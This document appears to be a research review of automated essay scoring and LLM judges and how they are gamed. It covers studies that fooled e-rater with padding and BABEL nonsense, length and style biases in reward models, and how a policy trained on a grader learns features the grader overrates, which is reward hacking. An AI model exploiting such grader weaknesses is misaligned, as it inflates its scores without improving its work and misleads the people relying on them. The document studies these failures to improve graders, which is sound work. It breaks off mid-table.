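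Perelman argues that length was central to e-rater because the program counted an essay's parts and measured how long they were. He goes a little too far in equating these parts with paragraphs, since the program could find several in one paragraph. The organization feature also stopped rising after three main points. But longer parts still raised the development feature, and a writer can lengthen a part without adding a reason.

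In practice, e-rater scored mechanics only by the errors it could detect. Perelman cites studies in which Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detected about 25% of preposition errors and 40% of article errors. It recognized non-standard verb forms much more reliably. He suggests this difference may partly explain why, on the GRE, e-rater scored native Mandarin speakers higher than human raters did and African American test takers lower. ETS researchers offered another possible explanation for the scores from mainland China, where coaching schools have students memorize long passages. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, but e-rater would still reward its grammar and structure.

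### Essays written to fool the program

In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) invited specialists in writing, linguistics, testing and software to trick e-rater, an automated essay-scoring program. The specialists wrote GRE essays they expected e-rater to score higher, or lower, than the essays deserved, and human readers scored the same essays. The readers came within one point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater came within one point of the readers only 65% of the time. That is not far above the 44% expected if both scores were picked at random from 1 to 6.

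The specialists were more successful at raising the score than lowering it. This makes sense because padding and repetition are easy to add, whereas an essay that e-rater underrates has to be good without the usual signs of quality. Repetition worked well enough that ETS changed the program. In a later summary of *Stumping e-rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014) report that newer versions flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them straight to human raters.

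The 65% is weak evidence of e-rater's accuracy on ordinary exams, where hardly anyone writes like this. It is more relevant to training, because a policy also generates many texts and shifts towards those that score well.

Perelman went further and tested essays that had no meaning. In 2014, he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which turns up to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. One essay contains the phrase "student is both inquisitive and tranquil." All four scoring programs the team could access gave such essays high marks.

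To test e-rater, Perelman paid for ETS's online practice version of the GRE writing exam. It accepted essays of up to 1,000 words, twice as many as BABEL normally produced, so he made longer essays by mixing the paragraphs of two texts generated from the same keywords. He submitted 19 pairs, each with one essay arguing for a position and one analyzing somebody else's argument. All 38 essays scored between 4 and 6 on the six-point scale, and 16 scored 6. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words.

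An essay could therefore get top marks from e-rater without any argument. Shuffling the paragraphs of two texts together would ruin a real argument, but essays made this way still scored well. The test can't show how much each feature contributed, because BABEL essays combine length, rare words and the expected structure. The concentration of top marks just below the word limit suggests length mattered a lot. So does an anecdote Perelman takes from Mark Shermis, an advocate of machine scoring, who ran the 271-word Gettysburg Address through several early programs and got only 2s and 3s.

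Perelman describes a more controlled test of vocabulary by ETS researchers, in which Bejar and colleagues (2014) replaced 5% of the words in existing essays with longer, rarer ones. The scores rose only modestly. Because the essays otherwise stayed the same, this result comes closer to isolating the effect of rare words. But 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay, and a student seeking a higher score, or a policy trained for one, could replace more.

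### The case for machine scoring

Attali and Burstein didn't regard e-rater's agreement with human raters, which its defenders cited, as sufficient evidence that it was valid. They note that software that considers only length is clearly not valid, yet can agree with human raters almost as well as humans agree with each other. When they compared e-rater's scores with those of a second human rater on more than 25,000 essays, agreement was at least as good as between the two humans in every testing program they studied, except for one type of prompt on the GMAT, the business school exam.

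Their preferred evidence was consistency between essays. Almost 2,000 school students had each written two essays on different prompts. The correlation between a student's two scores was 0.59 for e-rater and 0.58 for the average of two human raters. Consistency is an advantage in an exam, since a student's result should not depend much on the prompt. But some students write long essays on every prompt, so scores based only on word count might be consistent too.

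Comparisons with evidence from outside the exam avoid this problem. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, found that e-rater's scores and human scores were related to other signs of writing skill in reasonably similar ways, with modest correlations for both. Attali and Burstein say that in related work by the same team, the correlations were somewhat weaker for e-rater. So e-rater's scores carried information about how well people write, though perhaps less than human scores did.

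The practical defence of e-rater was that it didn't have to score essays alone. On the GMAT, it served as a second rater alongside a human. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes a "check score" arrangement, which compares e-rater's mark with another assigned mark. Using e-rater was attractive because ETS received more than 1.3 million GRE essays in 2012, and human raters are expensive and make errors of their own.

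Filters were the remaining safeguard. E-rater already flagged essays that were off topic, oddly organized or unusually long or short, and in 2018 the ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a filter for BABEL essays. Perelman replied that exams didn't need this filter, because students can't run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorize rare words and inflate their sentences, which the filter would probably miss.

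He also looked at the marks that the updated e-rater gave the BABEL essays in the ETS study, which varied by exam. Essays for the two GRE-style tasks got 3s and 4s, while about three-quarters of the argument essays for what was probably a teachers' exam got 5s. On what were probably the two TOEFL tasks, essays arguing for a position got 4s and nearly all those comparing two sources got 5s. In real use, these marks would not have counted, because flagged essays don't receive an e-rater score. But they show that ETS had added a check before the scoring formula, while the formula itself still couldn't tell sense from nonsense.

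These defences are much weaker when the score is used for training. Human second readers are too slow and expensive to check every sample, so they can't correct most of the rewards. A filter catches the tricks its designers have thought of, but the model can learn others during training. Agreement on ordinary essays is measured before anyone has optimized against the grader.

Similar evidence now supports LLM judges. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI and Google models mark about 1,500 Estonian trial exam essays by the official rubric. The models' marks tended to fall within the range of the human marks. However, the human marks are a fairly loose standard. In 2024, 60% of the 96 appeals against marks on the real upper secondary exam led to a higher score. Karjus and colleagues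 want teachers or trained assessors to remain responsible for the final mark, and cite earlier studies in which LLM judges tended to reward surface fluency over deeper reasoning.

### Length and layout

An LLM judge would very likely mark down a page of BABEL nonsense, so its biases are easier to find by comparing texts that make sense. Length is the simplest feature to manipulate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be verbose.

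The model's abilities were the same in both cases, but its concise answers may have left out something useful, which the judge would be right to penalize. Dubois and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, and used it to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. The range shrank to between 41.9% and 51.6%. The adjustment also raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of models and that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had favored length more than people do.

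People give it some credit too. The organizers of Chatbot Arena published their own analysis, *Does Style Matter?*, in 2024. They extended the Bradley–Terry model so that a vote could depend on the style of the answers as well as on which models wrote them:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_j \gamma_j z_j\Big)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_j$ is the standardized difference between the answers on style feature $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is the influence of that feature. The coefficient $\gamma_j$ was 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation ahead on length should win about 56% of votes, and an answer equally far ahead on headings should win 50.6%.

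Several models changed places in the ranking once the organizers controlled for style. But people voted on answers as the models happened to write them, so the regression can't show whether voters liked length itself or the extra information that often came with it. If length partly reflects effort or knowledge, controlling for it also removes some real quality. The influence of formatting, which had small coefficients, is hard to separate from that of length because answers with many headings also tend to be long.

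*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a proper experiment. It pairs a correct answer with one that contains a subtle error, both written by the same model so that differences in writing habits would not reveal which answer was wrong. Each answer comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A grader has to prefer the correct answer in all nine combinations of styles.

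The best reward model in the study, an 8-billion-parameter classifier from the Skywork family, chose the correct answer in 74.7% of cases when both answers had the same style. Accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and fell to 46.6% when the wrong answer did, below the 50% expected from guessing. Changing only the style therefore shifted accuracy by about 42 percentage points, and was enough to cancel the effect of an error that the model could often detect.

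That figure no longer describes the best classifiers. Skywork's second generation, released in 2025, includes a model of the same size that averages above 90% on RM-Bench. Even with perfect accuracy in the other two conditions, it would need more than 70% in the hardest one to reach that average. Developers can evidently reduce this bias a great deal with better preference data. It's less clear how far the improvement extends to essays, because RM-Bench covers chat, code, maths and safety, where a bad answer contains a definite mistake or breaks a rule. A weak argument in an essay often consists of true sentences that don't support the conclusion.

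### Vocabulary and fluent style

Academic papers are a better substitute for essays and reports than chat answers are, because they are longer and have to make a case. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference to see how LLM judges treat papers by people and by models. They took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write competing papers from the same keywords. DeepSeek-R1 then played three reviewers and an area chair, who scored each paper from 1 to 10 before and after a simulated rebuttal. Papers with an average score of at least 6 counted as accepted.

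The human-written papers scored 5.94 on average and the LLM-written papers 6.21. In comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the LLM paper won 66% of the time and the human paper 26%, with the rest tied. The simulated conference accepted 78% of the LLM papers and 49% of the human ones. The pattern also appeared with GPT-4o, Qwen3 and a small version of Gemini 2.5 as reviewers, so it was not just due to DeepSeek scoring its own prose higher.

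The model that wrote the LLM papers predicted their experimental results because running the experiments would have been too slow. This makes the reviewers' high marks look worse, since they went to well-presented findings that nobody had obtained. However, the reviewers had only the papers to go on, and a human reviewer might have missed this too.

Human annotators compared 15 pairs of papers and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgements and the LLM-written paper in 33.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' preference for the LLM papers is a bias. However, they chose the pairs in which the reviewers favoured the LLM paper by the largest margin, and a judge's most extreme verdicts tend to include its worst errors. The annotators might have disagreed less with the reviewers on randomly chosen pairs.

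Their better evidence on style comes from an experiment in which a language model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 on a ten-point scale once the model had polished 40% of the text. That 0.25-point gain is nearly as large as the gap between the human and LLM papers. With the acceptance threshold at 6, it could change the decision on a paper just below it.

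Part of the gain might be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to rise on a second measurement. The papers' starting average was below the average for all the human papers, so some of them may have scored low by chance. But scores rose with the share of the text that the model had edited, which chance would not explain. The editing may also have made some arguments clearer, in which case the reviewers were right to reward it. It is difficult to change the wording and keep the content fixed when a writer's meaning depends on the wording.

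Li and colleagues also found that the LLM papers were shorter than the other set, with shorter sentences and paragraphs. So the reviewers did not simply favour length, as GPT-4 had done in AlpacaEval. Every paper in this comparison was already long, and beyond a certain point extra length may add little to an impression of thoroughness.

The LLM papers also had a higher proportion of distinct words, 0.43 compared with 0.26 for the human papers. This gap is partly an artefact of length, since longer texts repeat common words more often. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, a readability measure that combines sentence length with syllables per word, is better evidence of a difference in vocabulary. It was higher for the LLM papers even though their sentences were shorter, so their words must have been longer. Page's program and e-rater had used a similar measure of word length as a sign of good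 diction.

These correlations don't show which feature the reviewers responded to. Polishing moved most of the measured features closer to those of the LLM papers at once, so even the editing experiment can't separate the effect of longer words from that of more varied vocabulary. Separating them would require an edit that changed only one feature, like the word replacements that ETS tried on e-rater.

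Tone may matter as well as vocabulary. Human papers with more negative keywords in the abstract, on subjects such as bias, risk and attacks, got lower scores. LLM papers with more of these keywords got higher scores, but their abstracts stayed positive in tone. About 5% of the human papers remained below the threshold after five rounds of revision, and real reviewers had accepted one of them at ICLR 2024. The link between negative keywords and scores is only a correlation in a small sample, but a bias against negative tone would be a problem in a grader of arguments, because writing a good essay often means explaining what is wrong with something.

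### Readers who mark the same style down

Human readers can also penalize a model's style. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each application included five short essays, and applicants had to confirm they had written these without prohibited help, which from 2023 explicitly included generative AI. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT's release. In 2025, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants.

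Essay quality improved unevenly over the same period. Isley and colleagues had a language model score every essay on seven dimensions, then weighted the scores to match the ratings that five admissions officers gave to a sample of essays. The weighted scores correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings. Grammar, style and clarity improved a lot after ChatGPT appeared. Essays improved less on the substantive dimensions, which included whether the essay answered the prompt and whether it showed leadership or a commitment to public service.

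Even so, applicants with AI-written essays were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted in the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles. Most of that gap had nothing to do with the essay, since it fell to 1.5 points once Isley and colleagues adjusted for around 400 facts about the applicants, such as test scores and age. A grader trained only on the raw admissions decisions could easily learn to penalize AI-like prose about five times as heavily as the adjusted estimate warrants.

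The penalty grew to 2.6 points per essay when Isley and colleagues also adjusted for essay quality. AI-written essays were stronger on average, so applicants who used AI gained something from the better writing but lost more for some other reason. Isley and colleagues warn that this larger estimate may be biased, because AI use affects essay quality, and adjusting for a consequence of AI use can distort its estimated effect. Unmeasured differences between applicants could affect both estimates.

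To find out whether officers were reacting to the style, Isley and colleagues asked those who rated the sample how likely it was that AI had written each essay. Given one AI-written essay and one human-written essay, the officers would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They gave lower marks to essays they suspected were written by AI, even after the researchers adjusted for measured quality and for whether AI had written the essay.

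This contradicts *LLM-REVal* less directly than it may seem to. The program had banned AI, and an admissions essay is supposed to reveal something about the applicant, so an officer could fairly mark down an essay for sounding as if someone else had written it. A reader of a report on bus fares has less reason to care who wrote it. The officers' suspicions also weren't very accurate. GPTZero classified as human about a third of the essays they considered more likely to be AI than human, so some applicants may have lost marks for writing their own essays in a style that resembled a model's.

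## Holistic and analytic scoring in educational measurement

An admissions officer who marks an essay down because they suspect a machine wrote it is letting one impression affect another, an old problem in marking. Exam boards organize marking in two main ways. In holistic scoring, a rater reads the whole text and gives it one mark. In analytic scoring, the rater marks each criterion separately, and the board usually adds up the marks. Anyone who builds a reward model faces a similar choice between asking an LLM judge for a single mark and asking a verifier for a list of verdicts.

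### How examiners run each method

Both methods need raters who agree on what each mark means. A scoring guide describes the levels of the scale. Anchor papers, also called benchmarks, are real student texts that illustrate those levels. A rater who hesitates between a 3 and a 4 can compare the text with an example of each.

Schipolowski and Böhme (2016), in *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education*, scored the same texts with both methods. They had 1,365 German eighth-graders write short persuasive and informative pieces, such as a reply to a newspaper letter about young people's bad manners on the bus. One group of seven raters gave each text an overall mark on a five-level scale. In later rounds, with the texts reshuffled, the same raters marked content, style and language correctness on four-level scales, with anchor papers for every level. The other group answered 14 yes-or-no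 questions about each text's language, structure and content. A text that showed no understanding of the task automatically failed the other content criteria.

Each rater had about 80 hours of training. For every writing task, the raters practised on 40 to 60 texts and then discussed those they disagreed on.

Trained raters still mark differently, so important exams often use double marking, in which two raters mark each text independently. If their marks differ by more than a set amount, typically one point, a more experienced rater adjudicates. The second rater shouldn't see the first mark, because people drift towards a mark they have already seen.

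A standard result, the Spearman–Brown formula, gives the benefit of adding raters. Let $\rho$ be the reliability of one rater's marks, meaning the share of the variation in marks that reflects differences between the texts and not disagreement between raters. The average of $n$ raters then has reliability

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading law exams, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The formula predicts about 0.73 for the average of two professors' marks. It assumes that raters' errors are independent, which becomes a problem when the raters are language models.

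### What each method is good for

Analytic marks help diagnose weaknesses in a student's writing. A student who gets 5 for grammar and 2 for evidence knows what to work on, but one who gets only an overall 3 does not. Analytic marks can also be checked against the essay. If a rater records that an essay answers no objections, the candidate can point to a paragraph that does and ask for an explanation.

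The argument for holistic marks is that the parts of a text depend on one another. In the plain paragraph about free buses, the full buses on the school run matter because they add £90,000 to the cost, and the cost determines what each household pays. If a checklist had one point each for the cost, the crowded buses and the household bill, a text that mentioned all three without connecting them would get full marks, whereas a holistic rater can notice the missing connection.

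Analytic scoring can also punish one mistake several times. If a student overestimates what the town earns from fares, the net cost, the bill per household and perhaps the conclusion will also be wrong. Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner may not penalize a student again for a later step that is wrong only because of an earlier error. A human can apply that rule with some judgement, but a rubric has to specify which criteria depend on which.

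### Studies of reliability

*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a non-peer-reviewed survey of rubric-based reward models, cites better agreement between raters as one reason to borrow analytic scoring from education. Studies of human raters support this claim less firmly than the survey implies.

For Barkaoui's *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking* (2007), four teachers of English in Tunisia marked 24 essays, first with a holistic scale and then with separate scales for several traits. They agreed more when they used the holistic scale. The scores varied mainly because of differences between the teachers, and less because of the choice of scale.

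In Schipolowski and Böhme's study, individual criteria were less reliable than the holistic mark, but their sum was slightly more reliable. The holistic mark had a median reliability of 0.69 across the seven tasks, while the sum of all 14 criteria reached 0.73. For the yes-or-no criteria, the median was only 0.46 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is roughly comparable here. Adding up many unreliable judgements cancels some of their errors, much as averaging many raters does.

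They had to drop the vocabulary criterion from the analysis because raters disagreed about it on every task. For the persuasive tasks, they also dropped a criterion called "specific quality feature", which could be about anticipating a counter-argument, depending on the task, because nearly all the texts got the same verdict. A yes-or-no item about the more demanding part of an argument can therefore fail to distinguish between texts if hardly any writer attempts that part.

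Two other studies favour analytic scoring. In *An investigation into rater performance*, Park and Yan (2019) studied nine certified raters of an English placement test. With a holistic scale, each rater was fairly consistent, but the raters didn't agree well with one another. A yes-or-no scale derived from the holistic one improved both consistency and agreement. In *Analytic or holistic?*, Jönsson, Balan and Hartell (2021) randomly assigned 74 Swedish teachers to one method or the other. The analytic group agreed more, though the difference was statistically significant only for English and not for mathematics. However, although analytic scoring is supposed to make reasons visible, the analytic group referred to the criteria less often than the holistic group when justifying their grades, and often just named a grade level.

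The Swedish result is the most convincing comparison of methods here because it used random assignment. Barkaoui's teachers always used the holistic scale first, and Park and Yan's raters had already worked with their holistic scale before they got the new one. But setting grades differs somewhat from marking a single essay, and none of the results shows that one method is more reliable everywhere. In the German study, a single verdict on one criterion was not very reliable even after 80 hours of training, so a reward that depends heavily on one item needs unusually good evidence for that item. The German texts also averaged only 76 to 100 words, and a verifier checking a long report can miss much more.

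### Halo effects and validity

Raters can agree closely and still all be wrong. One cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression, or impression of one quality, affects the marks for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after he found that army officers' ratings of their men on supposedly separate qualities were too closely correlated. A rater who likes the smooth sentences of the polished bus paragraph might also give it a good mark for evidence, since it mentions "research", even though it cites none.

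If a rater's overall impression of a text strongly influences the score for each quality, known as a halo effect, analytic scoring only records that impression, and does so more slowly than holistic scoring. In Schipolowski and Böhme's study, the correlation between content and style scores, corrected for disagreement between raters, ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 across the four tasks for which they report it. This could reflect a halo effect, or good writers may be good at both. Raters scored each quality in a separate round, which should have weakened any halo effect, but they may still have remembered texts they liked.

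The overall mark correlated more strongly with content (0.94 to 0.98) than with language correctness (0.65 to 0.76). These trained raters evidently could look past spelling and grammar when judging a whole text. This is encouraging for holistic scoring, although a content mark covers much more than the soundness of an argument.

The halo effect threatens validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, distinguished two general threats to validity. One is construct under-representation, in which the score misses part of the quality it is supposed to measure. A rubric for the bus essay might check for a cost, a list of losers and an answer to an objection, but not for whether the conclusion follows. An essay could then meet every criterion and still recommend something that its own figures rule out.

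Nagl reports what may be an example of this from a Polish study. An LLM judge, given an exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, scored three model-written court judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Either the criteria gave those errors too little weight or the LLM judge didn't detect them.

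Messick's other threat is construct-irrelevant variance, in which the score reflects something other than the quality being measured. Nagl cites studies in which law students' grades rose with legible handwriting, legal jargon and length. Handwriting is a clear case because it has nothing to do with legal skill, but length may partly reflect how many legal issues a student found. Both threats can affect the same score. For example, e-rater rewarded longer parts of an essay but didn't check whether the reasons supported the thesis.

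Michael Kane, another measurement theorist, proposed that a claim of validity should take the form of an argument, with evidence for every step from the performance to the decision. Suppose a college uses one 40-minute essay to place students in an advanced writing course. The first step, scoring, assumes that the mark reflects the quality of this essay. The second, generalization, assumes that the student would get a similar mark from another rater or on another topic. The third, extrapolation, assumes that the essay predicts how well the student writes coursework with time and sources. The last step is the decision to place students by this mark, which assumes that they will do better in the course it puts them in. High agreement between raters supports part of the second step but provides little evidence for the others.

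In Kane's approach, a score is valid for a particular use, and evidence for one use may not support another. Using a score as a reward is a new use, which requires that the score reflect the quality of texts the policy hasn't written yet, and evidence that raising the score makes writing better for readers. A study of agreement on student essays doesn't address either requirement.

### Language models as essay raters

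How well language models do the raters' job is easier to test, and Kucia and colleagues tested it with both kinds of scoring. Their main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which is common in research on essay scoring. If $O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that got mark $i$ from the humans and $j$ from the model, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if the two sets of marks were paired at random, then

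$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

Kappa is also lower when a rater is consistently strict. Suppose humans give five essays 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The essays are ranked in the same order, but the average squared difference between the scores is 1. Pairing the scores at random would give an average of 5, so kappa is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8.

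Kucia and colleagues tested how well five open-weight models, three from the Llama 3.1 family and two from the GPT-OSS family, score essays without training for the task. ASAP 2.0, the holistic dataset, has about 24,700 essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. The two analytic datasets contain essays by learners of English, about 6,500 in ELLIPSE and 8,500 in DREsS. One version of the prompt named only the traits and the scale, and the other added the full rubric. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model agreed best with humans on all three datasets, ahead of the 405-billion-parameter version.

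| Dataset | Scoring | Kappa with short prompt | Kappa with full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall mark | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE | Six traits | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DREsS | Three traits | 0.41 | 0.39 |

The holistic score is the best of these, but the datasets also differ in their writers, scales and human raters, so they do not isolate the effect of the scoring method. The weaker models did much worse, and GPT-OSS with 120 billion parameters never exceeded 0.30.

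The Llama model marked correctness more strictly than human raters did. On ELLIPSE's five-point scale, its marks for grammar and conventions (which include punctuation) were about one point lower than theirs, while its marks for cohesion were only 0.12 lower. On DREsS, with the short prompt, its marks were half a point lower than the human marks for language and 0.18 points higher for content. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human raters make allowances when the message is clear, and that models without information about the writers may mark their work against the standard of an idealized native speaker.

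Machine graders may not always be lenient on form, but even a strict grader can reward it heavily. Severity lowers the average mark, while the reward for form depends on how much the mark changes from one text to another. If a model takes a point off every essay for grammar, the essay with the best grammar still scores highest on that trait.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate of kappa with the constant difference in severity between the model and human raters removed. On ELLIPSE, kappa rises from 0.20 to about 0.49 for grammar and from 0.32 to about 0.50 for all six traits together. On DREsS, it rises from 0.46 to about 0.56 for language but stays close to 0.40 for organization and content. A good part of the low agreement on analytic marks therefore comes from the difference in severity. After this adjustment, the model agrees with human raters on DREsS more closely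 about language than about content.

*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with longer texts. Three models marked 141 literature reviews by graduate students, averaging about 1,300 words, on nine criteria. Their marks were closest to the human marks on the choice of sources, citation, grammar and vocabulary. They were further away on the quality of key components, the logic of the structure, the clarity of ideas, coherence and the use of connecting words. The models were from 2024, and later ones may follow structure better.

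#### Short prompts and full rubrics

In analytic scoring, short trait labels beat the full rubric in seven of Kucia and colleagues' ten comparisons and tied in one. In holistic scoring, the full rubric helped all five models. Kucia and colleagues explain this by saying that long descriptions of many traits interfere with one another, which is plausible but untested. Wang and colleagues compared a single prompt covering all nine criteria with a separate prompt for each. Separate prompts tended to agree slightly better with humans, so interference may be real but small.

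This finding seems to conflict with the evidence that detailed rubrics help. Nagl reports that on four American law exams, GPT-5's marks correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's rubric and at 0.66 to 0.80 without it. The content of the rubrics probably explains much of the difference between the studies. The professors' rubrics said what to look for in answers to a particular exam, while those in Kucia and colleagues' study described good syntax or organization in general, which a model can largely guess from the label. Even specific rubrics don't always help. On German law exams, a grading scheme improved GPT-5's agreement with humans but reduced GPT-5.1's.

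#### Length again

Kucia and colleagues also compared scores with word counts. On ASAP 2.0, human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with length, and the Llama model's marks had a correlation of only 0.47. They conclude that verbosity influenced the model less than it influenced the humans, but the lower correlation is no evidence of this, because random error in a mark weakens its correlation with everything, including length. The model's marks had a correlation of roughly 0.6 with the human ones (again estimated from the published figures). If they were just the human marks plus random error, their correlation with length would be about 0.6 × 0.71, or 0.43, which is close to the observed 0.47.

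On DREsS, the model's marks and the human marks had almost equal correlations with length. On ELLIPSE, the correlation was 0.33 for the model and only 0.18 for the human raters. Noise can't explain a difference in that direction, so the model probably gave length, or something correlated with it, more credit than the human raters did.

### Which practices carry over to reward models

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubrics now used with language models back to educational measurement. They distinguish holistic, analytic and "atomic" rubrics. In an atomic rubric, every criterion is a minimal yes-or-no statement. However, exam boards rely on much more than the rubric, and some of their other practices carry over to language models better than others.

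In principle, anchors work well for LLM judges too. The reference texts that improved LLM judges in earlier experiments already serve partly as anchors, because they give the judge something to compare with. A fuller set would include weak and middling texts too, although six anchor reports of 9,000 tokens each would add 54,000 tokens to every call. Weak student essays tend to have bad grammar as well as bad arguments, so they can't show a judge which of the two should lower the score. A fluent but empty anchor with a low mark, like the polished bus paragraph, would be more useful. Anchors also go out of date as the policy improves and most of its texts surpass the best anchor.

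Calibration against human marks is less useful than it looks. For exams, Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating a model's bias from a small set of human-marked essays and subtracting it. Five essays were enough to detect the bias on grammar, though detecting the tiny bias of the best holistic set-up took 515 essays in one part of the dataset and 1,460 in the other. To see what this correction would do for GRPO, write the mark for text $i$ as

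$$m_i = q_i + s + b f_i + e_i$$

where $q_i$ is the text's quality, $s$ the grader's severity, $f_i$ the amount of some surface feature, $b$ the undeserved credit for each unit of that feature, and $e_i$ random error. GRPO subtracts the group's average mark, which leaves

$$m_i - \bar m = (q_i - \bar q) + b(f_i - \bar f) + (e_i - \bar e)$$

Correcting for a grader's severity changes nothing in training, because severity cancels out, unless the grader is so strict that many texts get the same mark at the bottom of the scale. Calibration for training would have to estimate $b$ for each feature the policy might exploit. This requires pairs of texts that differ in the feature but not in quality, and human-marked essays don't usually come in such pairs.

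Designers of rubric-based rewards have adopted separable criteria more readily than any other practice from educational measurement. Chen and colleagues define a rubric's criteria as "mutually independent units". In the German data, language correctness was the quality most clearly separate from the rest, while content and style were hard to tell apart. If that holds more widely, a rubric can cover surface correctness with one distinct item but has to spread the quality of an argument over several overlapping ones. The overlap also makes it hard to determine how much each item affects the score, whatever weight the rubric gives it.

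Nagl describes an experiment that favours holistic judgement. Practising lawyers assessed answers written at three quality levels. When they compared answers in pairs, their judgements correlated at 0.91 with the intended order, but their rubric scores correlated at only 0.15. GPT-5.4 also did better with pairs, at 0.38 compared with 0.20 for rubric scores. However, the experimenters created the quality levels by prompting a model, which raised or lowered all the qualities of an answer together. Real answers can be strong in one respect and weak in another, and rubrics are better suited to recording that.

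Developers can easily copy the way exam boards monitor raters. The boards mix scripts with known marks into a rater's pile to check whether the rater has become stricter or more lenient. An LLM judge needs the same check whenever its provider updates the model. Nagl cites a case in which updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. A developer can avoid such shifts by keeping the same version throughout a training run. But with the version fixed, the known scripts will get much the same marks at the end of the run as at the start, even if the policy has learned to produce a kind of text that the judge overrates. People have to mark samples of the policy's current output to detect this.

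Double marking by several models is weaker than double marking by people. Wang and colleagues found that the models agreed with one another much more than with the human raters, which suggests that they share some errors. Averaging removes only the errors that differ, so three similar judges may be little better than one, and high agreement among them isn't evidence that they are right.

### A student writes once

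Examiners developed their scoring methods for candidates who write one essay and perhaps learn their mark weeks later. Training a language model adjusts its policy to the grader over thousands of steps. Students also adapt to exams, through coaching and memorized passages, but they see few marks and have other reasons to write well. When a policy is trained only on the score, nothing else pushes it toward good writing.

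Different scoring errors matter in exams and in training. Random error is a serious problem in an exam because one careless rating may fail a candidate. In training, it slows learning but largely averages out over thousands of texts. Constant severity can also fail a candidate, but GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's mean reward. An exam board can often tolerate giving a little credit for a feature that most candidates don't know about or can't easily produce, but a policy can learn to produce that feature to raise its reward.

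Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of texts as answering the main objection, and most of these contain a sentence like "Critics may disagree, but the evidence is clear." An exam board would probably consider 98% accuracy excellent. But if a policy in training writes 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, the verifier wrongly accepts about 320 of them, and each gets a higher reward than it deserves. Training on these rewards makes the sentence more common, so the verifier's error rate soon rises far above 2%.

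There is some direct evidence that optimized text fits the particular grader it was optimized against. Nagl reports that in his earlier work, prompts optimized against a strict judge of law exams overfitted to that judge's preferences, while prompts optimized against a lenient judge transferred better. That experiment changed only the model's instructions, so it is only a mild version of what training can do. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* warns that a fixed rubric may become incomplete or exploitable as the policy changes, and that adding criteria for each new trick is laborious.

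## How fixed weights decide which essay wins

A rubric designer who gives argument a weight of 40 out of 100 points probably expects it to have the most influence on which essay scores highest. But a criterion separates two essays only if they get different marks on it. If marks for argument are all close together while marks for citation format range from 0 to 1, citation format can decide the result even if it is worth only 10 points.

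### A well-argued essay that loses

Suppose a verifier scores two essays from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria. One essay argues well but has clumsy sentences, some errors and badly formatted citations. The other is polished, but its argument is thin.

| Criterion | Weight | Well-argued essay | Polished essay | Lead of the well-argued essay, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | +12.00 |
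| Evidence | 20 | 0.70 | 0.50 | +4.00 |
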